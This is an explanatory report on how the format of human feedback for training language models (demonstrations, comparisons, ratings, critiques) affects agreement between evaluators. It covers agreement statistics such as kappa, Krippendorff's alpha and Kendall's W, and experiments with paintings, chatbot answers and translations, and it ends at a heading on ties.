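# How Feedback Format Affects Agreement Between Evaluators: Demonstrations, Comparisons, Ratings and Critiques

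## The four feedback formats and how agreement is measured

Developers of language models rely on human feedback to turn a system that predicts text into one that gives useful answers. They recruit evaluators to judge a model's outputs or write better ones, then train the model on this feedback. Evaluators often disagree, sometimes because they are careless and sometimes because they want different things from an assistant. The feedback format partly determines how much of each kind of disagreement ends up in the data.

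Most feedback takes one of four formats. In a demonstration, the evaluator produces the answer or action that the model should have produced. In a comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two outputs, or sometimes can call a tie. A rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale, commonly 1 to 5. A critique is a written account of what is good or wrong in an output.

Suppose a user doesn't want to lend her brother the £2,000 he has asked for, and she asks a chatbot what to say to him. Answer A is a two-line refusal, ready to send. Answer B is longer. It refuses, gives a short reason, and suggests offering to go through his bills with him. Two evaluators, Priya and Tom, might give the following feedback.

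| Format | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "I'm not going to lend you money, but come over on Sunday and we'll look at the bills." | "Say no today and leave out the reason. He'll only argue with it." |
| Comparison | B is better | B is better |
| Rating (1 to 5) | A: 4, B: 5 | A: 2, B: 3 |
| Critique | "A is fine but curt. B sounds like family." | "A leaves him with nothing to do next. B fixes that, though the reason invites a row." |

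The two evaluators agree on the comparison, but their ratings differ for both answers, although each puts B one point above A. Their demonstrations share hardly any phrases, yet it would be odd to call either one a mistake. Their critiques favour the same answer for different reasons. This case is invented, and a different one could reverse the pattern. If both evaluators had thought the answers equally good and given each a 4, their ratings would match exactly, but they could easily disagree if forced to choose.

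Developers use each format differently in training. They train a model to imitate demonstrations directly, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons are usually used to train a reward model, a second model that learns to give higher scores to the outputs people chose. The developer then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. Together, these two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, report that an influential early pipeline had evaluators choose among several outputs at once, which yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons from k outputs, while most recent projects train their reward models only on two-way choices. A reward model can also learn from ratings, by predicting the score itself. With critiques, a person or a model rewrites the answer to address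 the criticism, and the developer trains on the rewritten version. In Constitutional AI, the model writes both the critique and the revision. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, cite this method as a way of doing without direct human preferences.

### Four sources of disagreement

When Priya gives answer A a 4 and Tom gives it a 2, the gap may come from error or inattention. Tom may have misread the prompt, or he may have been tired by his ninetieth item of the afternoon. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The interviewees tended to blame fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a text's mood from its keywords, more than deliberate cheating.

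The gap may also come from scale use, an evaluator's habits with a rating scale. Some people score leniently, and some never use the ends of the scale. Tom's 3 could express the same opinion as Priya's 5. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites evidence that agreeable and conscientious people score more leniently, and that finer scales produce more variation than binary labels. A plain comparison avoids these habits because it has no scale, but a comparison that also asks "how much better?" allows them again.

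Evaluators may also disagree because the task is ambiguous. In an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the instructions say only "rate how helpful the answer is", and one evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Harvey and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the item itself lacks needed information, such as whether the brother is about to be evicted. Better instructions fix only the ambiguity in the task.

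The remaining disagreement is legitimate difference, which is stable and comes from differing values, needs or tastes. Tom thinks reasons invite arguments and Priya thinks a bare refusal is unkind, and no retraining would or should change that. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" so that researchers would stop treating such cases as noise. Kraus and Kroll expect legitimate difference to increase as tasks move from counting things on the page, such as how often a name appears, towards judgements that draw on people's own beliefs and experiences, such as whether a remark is sexist.

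The distinctions matter because each cause of disagreement needs a different response. A developer can retrain a careless evaluator, correct for a lenient one and rewrite a vague instruction, but a legitimate difference has to stay in the data or the model will learn from only some of the people it serves. Managers often misjudge the cause. Harvey and colleagues point to research in which annotation managers treated all low-agreement work as error and refused to pay large numbers of evaluators, when disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the task was unclear. Over-correcting can produce agreement on poor classifications. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a project that classified television programmes by violence under very tight definitions. Its coders agreed closely, but they put a show of comic home videos in the same category as an action crime series.

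Labels alone also don't show whether a disagreement comes from error or legitimate difference. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate the two on a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four evaluators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels on 500 items, chosen because earlier evaluators had disagreed on them. The evaluators then judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. The number of items with more than one remaining label fell after self-review and fell much further after peer review, so much of the apparent variety was error. Some items still had more than one label after both rounds. The larger drop under peer review may overstate the amount of error, since a peer can reject an unusual but defensible reading.

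### Asking the same person twice

A cheaper check is test-retest agreement, which is how often one evaluator gives the same answer to the same item later. If Tom scores answer A at 2 today and 4 next week, his disagreement with Priya today is weak evidence about his values. If he gives it a 2 both times, his side of the disagreement is at least consistent. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single round of labels, however many people take part.

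Retests sometimes show large inconsistencies. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one evaluator had scored the same greeting, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call such a response a non-attitude, meaning that the person had no preference to report and gave a number because the form required one.

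In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) measured both how often evaluators agreed with each other and how often they agreed with themselves. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, including spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, and repeated the work two weeks later. They matched each other on 66.7% of labels and their own earlier answers on 74.2%, so they disagreed with themselves about three-quarters as often as they disagreed with each other. Both agreement rates are probably lower than an ordinary sample would give, because the items were ones on which earlier evaluators had disagreed.

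Abercrombie and colleagues used this contrast to build a two-by-two scheme. If people disagree with each other but stay consistent with themselves, the labels probably reflect different perspectives. If they also disagree with their own earlier answers, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work was poor. Their own test did not support the scheme. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories had no significant relation to the agreement figures. But the researchers had trouble agreeing on the sorting (their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), so it is hard to tell whether the scheme is wrong or the sorting was too unreliable to test it.

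*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them. They were more consistent when their first preference was strong. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better", but 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better", and the lower figure is hard to distinguish from chance. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction, since many close calls involve hardly any preference for a second evaluator to agree or disagree with.

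Two rating studies differ on whether disagreement between evaluators is stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), evaluators judged pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they judged the same pair twice, their scores differed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, even with the order of the responses reversed. The correlation between evaluators was 0.445 for judgements of meaning and 0.467 for overall judgements. This suggests that their differences were stable, although an average shift in points and a correlation are different measures. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), evaluators who had barely agreed on how subjective texts were rated a subset again. Two of them now correlated at 0.678, more closely than either did with their own earlier scores, so their first disagreement had not been stable. Part of this convergence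 is to be expected, because the subset included texts they had originally scored more than 50 points apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink on retesting.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that test-retest agreement doesn't detect consistent differences in how evaluators interpret a question. An evaluator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every retest while answering a different question from her colleague. Consistent answers rule out noise as the cause of a disagreement, but they don't show whether it comes from ambiguity, legitimate differences of opinion, or consistent habits in using the scale. The method also costs money, and people can answer from memory if the interval between tests is short. These may be some of the reasons so few researchers use it. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers reporting it in an archive of more than 80,000 on language processing.

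### From raw agreement to kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same label. It is simple to read, but people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and more often when there are few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes that part:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both evaluators kept their usual label frequencies but ignored the items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates pₑ by multiplying the two evaluators' shares for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when evaluators agree less often than they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of evaluators.

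If two evaluators compare the same 100 pairs of answers without ties, each choose the left-hand answer half the time, and agree on 75 pairs, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If they then score 100 answers from 1 to 5, each use every score 20 times, and give identical scores to 36 answers, chance agreement is 5 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2, so kappa is (0.36 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.2.

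On these figures the ratings look far worse. But this form of kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, even though the first two scores are much closer. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Under quadratic weighting, the penalty for a miss is the square of its distance, so gaps of one, two, three and four points have penalties of 1, 4, 9 and 16. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance, which is 4 for two people who use all five scores equally often. If 48 of the 64 misses are by one point and 16 are by two, the observed penalty is (48 × 1 + 16 × 4) / 100 = 1.12, and weighted kappa is 1 − 1.12/4 = 0.72. If the misses are instead distributed as chance would predict, with the same 36% of exact matches, the observed penalty is 3.2 and weighted kappa stays at 0.2.

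Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate course score chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with two people scoring each answer. All five scores came up about equally often. The two scores were identical for 35.7% of answers, one point apart for 36.3%, two points apart for 18% and further apart for 9.8%. Unweighted kappa would be about 0.2, while the quadratic weighted kappa they report is 0.48.

Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea, starting from disagreement:

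α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different evaluators gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between labels paired at random. The researcher chooses a distance that suits the data, such as 0 or 1 for unordered categories or the squared difference for scores. Alpha works with any number of evaluators and with missing labels, so it suits projects in which each evaluator sees only some of the items.

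Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings. If m evaluators each rank n outputs, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of the squared deviations of each output's rank total from the mean total. W runs from 0, when the totals are all equal, to 1, when all evaluators give the same order. Readers used to kappa can easily misjudge W, because its value for unrelated rankings depends on the number of evaluators. For example, two evaluators whose rankings have zero correlation get a W of 0.5.

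### Why a kappa for ratings and a kappa for comparisons are not like for like

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that scores from different agreement statistics are not always comparable, because each statistic makes different assumptions. Priya and Tom's ratings, for example, are perfectly correlated but never equal, so two statistics can give very different results on the same data. The labels often attached to kappa scores, such as "moderate" or "substantial", don't provide a common scale either, because their thresholds are conventions that researchers dispute.

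Using a single statistic does not solve the problem, because kappa depends on the number of labels. Raw agreement of 60% gives a kappa of 0.2 with two equally used labels, 0.4 with three and 0.5 with five. Uneven use of the labels has an even larger effect. During checks on *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants apply a user's stated preferences, one evaluator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5% because both evaluators accepted nearly everything. Kappa was therefore 0, even though they disagreed on only one pair.

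When evaluators can express no preference, researchers have to decide how to count ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people compare pairs of answers and rate those same answers. Their strict count of agreement requires both evaluators to give the same verdict, while their soft count also accepts any pair on which at least one evaluator had no preference. Under the strict count, people agreed on 59% of pairs when they compared the answers and 54% when their preferences were derived from their ratings. Under the soft count, they agreed on 81% and 86%. Which format produced more agreement therefore depended on how ties were counted.

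Filtering can affect measured agreement more than either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the answers whose two scores differed by three or more points, roughly a tenth of the total, weighted kappa for the ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.70. They report both figures, but a dataset published with only the filtered figure will appear to have much higher agreement than one whose makers kept every answer.

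Induced preferences remove part of the difficulty. An induced preference is a preference between two outputs that a researcher infers from the separate ratings one evaluator gave them. Priya's 4 and 5 become "B is better", and so do Tom's 2 and 3. The ratings now have the same labels as the comparisons and cover the same pairs, so the same statistic can measure agreement in both. The conversion also cancels any leniency that raises or lowers all of a person's scores equally, but it loses information, since a one-point gap and a four-point gap yield the same verdict. Dsouza and Kovatchev keep some of the strength of each preference by subtracting one score from the other, then cap the difference at two points either way to match the "a little better" and "much better" options in their comparisons. Ties still differ between the two formats. An induced tie appears whenever two answers get the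 same score, which is more likely on a coarse scale, whereas an evaluator who declares a tie in a comparison has looked at both answers and judged neither better.

### Demonstrations and critiques

Written feedback has no such conversion and no standard agreement statistic. Kappa and alpha both require a rule for when two responses match, or how far apart they are, and an estimate of how often they would match by chance. The rule and the estimate are easy to state when there are two choices or five scores. But two people who write an answer to the same prompt will almost never use the same words, and there is no limit to the number of good answers, so a verbatim match would mean very little. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to produce something or to give a personal preference.

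A researcher can still choose a distance, such as shared vocabulary or a third person's view of whether two answers give the same advice, and use it to compute alpha. The result depends heavily on that choice. Priya and Tom's demonstrations are nearly unrelated if judged by shared vocabulary, but a reader who asked only whether each refuses the loan would call them identical. James observes that there is no accepted scale for interpreting agreement scores even for marking passages in a text, a more constrained task for which several agreement measures exist.

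Measuring agreement between critiques is further complicated because two evaluators may reach the same verdict on an answer but name different faults, or name the same fault but disagree about how serious it is. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which collected people's reasons for judging whether one sentence follows from another, found that evaluators gave the same label based on different readings of the text in about 13% of cases, which a count of matching labels would have recorded as agreement. Reasons can be counted once they are sorted into categories, but people also differ on how to sort them. Alpha was 0.30 when the researchers' categories for the reasons ordinary evaluators had given were compared with the categories linguists had earlier assigned to the same kind of disagreement.

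## Why comparing should produce more agreement than scoring

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to say how good either one is. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. *Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that, under this law, the same object, such as an essay, can make a different impression on the person judging it from one occasion to the next. Researchers can't measure these impressions directly, but they can ask which of two objects has more of some quality and use many such answers to work out each object's place on a scale.

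In the simplest version of the law, known as Case V, impressions vary along a normal curve with the same spread for every object. The probability that item i beats item j is then

P(i beats j) = Φ((qᵢ − qⱼ) / t)

Here qᵢ and qⱼ are the qualities of the two items, t is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. Two equally good items each win half the time. The better item wins 84% of the time if the gap in quality is t, and 98% of the time if the gap is 2t.

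The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qᵢ − qⱼ)))

The two curves have nearly the same shape, but the logistic one is easier to fit, and developers commonly use it to train reward models on comparisons. With either curve, the model gives each item a single quality value that is the same for everyone. If Priya prefers one answer and Tom the other, the model treats the difference as noise.

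### Leniency and scale use

Ratings need a fuller model, because evaluators also differ in how they use the scale:

rating = item quality + evaluator's leniency + evaluator-by-item difference + noise

Leniency is how far an evaluator scores everything above or below the average evaluator. The evaluator-by-item difference is how much more or less she likes this particular item than its quality and her leniency would predict. Noise is whatever would change if she scored the item again. Subtracting one evaluator's scores for two items gives

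difference in ratings = gap in quality + difference in the evaluator-by-item terms + difference in noise

Leniency has dropped out, because it moved both scores by the same amount.

In the example of the brother's loan, suppose B has a quality of 4 and A a quality of 3, Priya's leniency is +1, Tom's is −1, and the other terms are zero. The model then produces Priya's scores (5 for B, 4 for A) and Tom's (3 for B, 2 for A). Now suppose Tom also dislikes long answers, which takes a point off B and adds one to A. His scores become 2 for B and 3 for A, so he prefers A. This disagreement comes from the evaluator-by-item term, so a comparison reveals it. All stable differences in ranking come from that term, whether they reflect people's values or a consistent misreading of the task.

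A comparison removes differences in leniency, but those differences may matter too. If the developer only accepts answers that score at least 4, both answers pass on Priya's original scores and fail on Tom's, even though the two evaluators agree completely in a comparison. Tom may just be a harsh marker, or he may think that neither answer is fit to send. Either would count as leniency in the model, and a comparison would discard it.

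Leniency distorts rankings most when different people score different items. If Priya had scored only A and Tom only B, A would have won 4 to 3, although both prefer B. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, make a similar objection to averaged ratings of paintings, which mix differences in quality with differences in how people use the scale. If everyone scores every item, a constant leniency shifts all the averages equally and doesn't change the ranking.

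Researchers can try to correct for leniency, for example by subtracting each evaluator's average score. This requires enough scores from each person and assumes that people's scales differ only by a constant amount, but one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might mean what another's 0.1 and 0.9 mean. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". Many researchers have concluded that, without assumptions about the scales, only the order of each person's scores is informative.

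Wang and Shah prove that scores can be more useful than rankings even when reviewers use scales that differ arbitrarily. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random, and each reviewer's scale can be any increasing function of quality. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so a rule that uses only their rankings can't pick the better paper more reliably than a coin toss. Always choosing the paper with the higher score isn't guaranteed to do better, and neither is any other deterministic rule. A randomized rule is guaranteed to do better if it picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises from 50% as the gap between the scores grows. One version sets this probability at (1 + w)/2, where w is the gap divided by one plus the gap.

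For example, suppose a strict reviewer would give the better paper 0.32 and the worse one 0.12, while a lenient reviewer would give them 0.92 and 0.72. If each reviews one paper, the lenient reviewer's score is always higher, so choosing the paper with the higher score is right half the time. When the lenient reviewer has the better paper, the gap is 0.8 and the chance rule picks correctly 72% of the time. When the strict reviewer has it, the gap is 0.4 and the rule picks correctly 36% of the time, for an average of 54%.

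The gain is small, and when the reviewers' scales already match, the rule is less accurate than taking the higher score. But the gain shows that scores contain information that rankings lack, even when nobody knows how the evaluators use the scale. Wang and Shah have careful work such as peer review in mind. They accept that in quick crowdsourced tasks people's scores may be inconsistent with the rankings they would give, and that ranking is often easier and faster.

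### When comparing is less noisy

When the same evaluator scores both items, a researcher can remove that evaluator's leniency by subtracting one score from the other, so any advantage of asking for a comparison instead must come from lower noise.

Let d be the gap in quality between two items and t the noise in a comparison. Each evaluator picks the better item with probability p = Φ(d/t). Two evaluators agree if both pick the better item or both pick the worse one:

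agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If d equals t, p is 0.841 and agreement is 0.708 + 0.025, or about 73%. Suppose instead that the evaluators score each item separately, with independent noise t in each score. The variances of the two scores add, so the difference between them has noise of √2 × t. This lowers p to Φ(1/√2), or 0.760, and agreement to about 64%.

The table gives the results for other gaps, assuming that no scores tie and that evaluators differ only through noise.

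| Gap in quality, as a multiple of t | Agreement when comparing | Agreement from separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 54% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 96% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99% | 97% |

Comparing improves agreement most when the gap in quality between two answers is moderate. When the gap is large, almost everyone agrees under either format, and when it is small, agreement falls towards 50% under both. A dataset of pairs of nearly equal answers will therefore show low agreement however the developer collects the feedback.

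The calculation assumes that a whole comparison is no noisier than a single score, which Thurstone's law doesn't guarantee. If an evaluator forms a separate impression of each item, and each impression is as noisy as a score, the comparison also has noise of √2 × t and its advantage disappears. Comparing does worse than scoring if its noise exceeds that level, which might happen when the evaluator has to keep two long documents in mind at once. It does better if seeing the items together removes some of the noise, for instance because the evaluator's mood or reading of the instructions affects both items equally.

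Stable differences between evaluators shrink the advantage of comparisons further. Suppose each evaluator's view of the gap varies around d with a standard deviation of t. When d equals t, agreement is 64% for comparisons and 60% for separate scores, so the advantage falls from about ten points to four. If t stays the same but the items are equally good on average (d = 0), two evaluators agree on only 50% of comparisons, but each would repeat her choice 67% of the time. Evaluators can therefore split evenly even when each has consistent preferences.

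### Crowd experiments on the noise in each format

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the noise in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They randomly assigned the 100 workers in each task either to score items or to compare them in pairs. They converted the scores into preferences between pairs of items, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers, such as the distance between two cities. The other two asked for opinions on advertising taglines and on the relevance of image search results, so for these they counted how often workers disagreed with each other.

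A year later, they published different figures for the same seven tasks in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The table shows both sets, with disagreement rates in the last two rows and error rates in the others.

| Task | Comparing (2014) | Scoring (2014) | Comparing (2015) | Scoring (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
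| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Comparing did better on all seven tasks in 2014 and on six in 2015. The median completion times are identical in the two papers for five of the tasks, so both papers probably use much the same responses. But the advantage for city distances shrank from 29 points to three, and the result for taglines reversed. The clearest and most stable gains are for circles and piano notes, where people judged something physical. The tagline and search result tasks are closer to judging a chatbot's answers, and they are the only ones that measure agreement directly. On these two tasks, the formats never differ by more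 than five points.

Workers also finished the comparison version faster in every task. For instance, they took a median of 31 seconds to compare ages and 70 seconds to estimate them. But the comparison version paired the same questions, so it probably required about half as many answers, and the time per answer may have been similar.

These results challenge the argument that asking for scores never does worse than asking for comparisons. The argument is that a score from 0 to 100 carries more information than a choice between two items, and a researcher can always turn scores into choices. Shah and colleagues reply that this would hold only if people compared items by privately scoring each one first, which they think people don't do. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on data from six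 of the tasks, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived from scores. The researchers repeatedly shuffled the two sets together to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one, and obtained a p-value of 0.003. The test treats every response as independent, although each worker gave several, so the evidence is probably weaker than this figure suggests. The test also doesn't show which format is more accurate.

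Developers usually care more about the combined result of many judgements than about the noise in each one. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out the smallest worst-case error that any method could guarantee. If N scores cover k items evenly, the average squared error per item is kσ²/N, where σ is the noise in a score. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error is also proportional to k/N and to the square of the comparison noise. Once there is enough data for these formulas to apply, collecting more therefore doesn't change which format is better. That depends on how noisy each format is and how widely the items vary in quality.

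The theory is less useful for deciding how much lower the comparison noise has to be. The multiplier for comparisons is known only to lie between two bounds, which even at their closest are 0.0002 and 80. With those bounds, comparing is certain to be better only if a score is about nine times as noisy as a comparison, and scoring is certain to be better only if a comparison is about 70 times as noisy as a score. Nearly every real task will fall between these thresholds. The advice in the 2014 paper is to run a small pilot on items with known answers and measure the noise in both formats.

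For three of the tasks, the researchers also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. Comparisons recovered the correct order better than scores in all three. For city distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.547 for comparisons and 0.085 for scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy, scores came slightly closer to the true values. Each worker used only one format, so a matched experiment would be needed to show how the same person would do under both.

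### Comparative judgement in essay marking

Education researchers have used comparisons in assessment since 1995 and call the method comparative judgement. Assessors see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a scale. Verhavert and colleagues analysed 27 sets of these results, mostly from schools and universities. Reliability averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.93.

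A reliability of 0.80 here means something quite different from a kappa of 0.80. The statistic is called scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = G² / (1 + G²)

SSR is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between the pieces of work. G is the spread of true quality divided by the typical error in estimating it. An SSR of 0.80 corresponds to a G of 2, meaning the spread is twice the error. SSR increases when the pieces vary more in quality or when each piece goes through more comparisons. Four times as many comparisons cut the error variance to about a quarter, which would raise an SSR of 0.50 to 0.80 even if assessors agreed no more often. In practice, assessments have needed about 10 to 14 comparisons per piece to reach an SSR of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90.

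Verhavert and colleagues investigated what the SSR measures by repeatedly dividing the assessors into two halves, fitting a scale to each half and correlating the two scales. They concluded that the SSR of a whole assessment is a good guide to this split-half correlation, and that the SSR of one half can be read as the correlation between two groups of assessors. Their test was lenient because they counted differences of up to 0.3 as small.

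Even on this reading, the SSR measures agreement between groups and is a poor guide to agreement between individuals. If 70% of assessors prefer one essay and 30% prefer another, two assessors picked at random agree 58% of the time, but two large panels will almost always put the essays in the same order. The SSR can therefore be high even when assessors remain divided. It can also be high when they share the same mistakes, and Yang and colleagues warn that assessors may converge on surface features that have little to do with quality.

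Adaptive pairing, in which the software uses earlier results to match essays that seem close in quality, can also inflate the SSR. Researchers can't observe the true spread of quality, so they estimate it by subtracting the estimated error from the spread of the results. Anything else that widens the spread of the results is then counted as real variation. Under adaptive pairing, an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck will next face other early winners, and if it wins about half of those comparisons, the model keeps it near the top. Under random pairing, it would also face weaker essays, and losses to those would lower its position.

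Splitting the assessors into halves doesn't fully solve this. *Scale Separation Reliability* notes that the software tracked all earlier pairs to avoid repeating them, so the two halves were not independent and the correlation between them may be too high. A better check is to have separate groups judge the same work from the start, as happened in five of the assessments.

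## Experiments in which the same people rate and compare the same items

In a matched experiment, unlike the Mechanical Turk studies, the same people rate and compare the same items, so a gap in agreement can't be due to one group being more careful. Recent experiments of this kind seem to conflict. Experts on Chinese painting agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, while students judging chatbot answers agreed about equally either way. Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers counted ties.

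### Designs and headline results

Zhao and colleagues recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting for a dataset called PPaint. It has 150 paintings of three kinds (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures), with 50 paintings and five experts for each kind. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, while a side panel showed reference paintings for the different score levels. After two days' rest, they compared paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. Each expert judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs. The ratings always came first, so the experts knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, which may have raised agreement.

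Zhao and colleagues then turned each expert's ratings into induced preferences on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the induced preferences. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% when the verdicts came from their ratings. The researchers also ranked the 50 paintings for each expert, once from the comparisons and once from the ratings. Kendall's W, which measures how closely the five experts' rankings matched, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

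In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, 33 students judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Half the pairs came from its "helpful" portion and half from its "harmless" portion. After an hour of training, the students scored each answer for "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. At a different time and in a different order, they chose the better answer in each pair and said how much better it was.

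Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences with their strength, but these figures measure different things. If both answers to one prompt are poor and both answers to another are good, two students can agree closely on all four scores without agreeing on which answer in either pair is better. Agreement on the direction of preference is a fairer test, and its weighted kappa was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for induced preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev report no evidence that comparing is easier or less ambiguous than scoring.

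*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats with professional translators. In the first, a translator reads one translation at a time and marks the type and severity of each error. A fixed formula turns the marks into a score, with a penalty of 5 points for most major errors and 1 point for most minor ones. In the second, the translator marks errors the same way but sees two translations side by side. In the third, the translator sees two translations and only says whether one is better or much better than the other, or whether they are about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

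Song and colleagues reduced every judgement to a preference or a tie and calculated Krippendorff's alpha. For English-to-German translations, alpha was 0.2345 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.3594 when they marked errors in two translations side by side, and 0.2402 when they only chose between translations. For Chinese-to-English, the figures were 0.2178, 0.2510 and 0.2380, in the same order. The Chinese-to-English figures exclude every passage worked on by one of the eight translators, who had marked far more errors than the others. This cut the set from 377 passages to 220. The researchers based the exclusion on the translator's behaviour in side-by-side marking, so it may have raised alpha for that format more than for the other two.

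*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which eight people did three tasks of ten questions each. They rated how well a caption fitted its image, chose which of two images had the better-fitting caption, and chose the better of two captions for the same image. Average kappa between evaluators was 0.69 for preferences derived from the ratings, 0.85 for comparisons across images and 0.78 for comparisons of captions for the same image. The same people did all three tasks, but the captions were mostly different in each.

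| Experiment | Statistic | Judged singly | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (Zhao and colleagues) | Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Paintings (Zhao and colleagues) | Kendall's W between experts' rankings | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Chatbot answers (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Weighted kappa, direction of preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot answers (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Weighted kappa, scores or strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
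| English-German translation (Song and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.2345 | 0.2402 choosing only, 0.3594 marking errors |
| Chinese-English translation (Song and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.2178 | 0.2380 choosing only, 0.2510 marking errors |
| Image captions, different items (Minni and colleagues) | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.85 across images, 0.78 within one image |

The results of a much larger project can't be interpreted in the same way. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human judgements of answers that 30 language models gave in ten Indian languages. Three people judged each item. In the comparisons, they picked an answer or called a tie, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.54. In the ratings, they scored each answer separately for language, task performance and made-up content rather than for overall quality. Marking an answer as gibberish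 gave it the lowest score on all three, so one shared decision could count as three agreements.

A like-for-like comparison of the two formats would need the same three people to do both tasks, with their scores combined into induced preferences on the same pairs. Watts and colleagues find lower agreement with scores than with comparisons, but this is agreement between people and a language model acting as judge.

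### How ties produce the conflict

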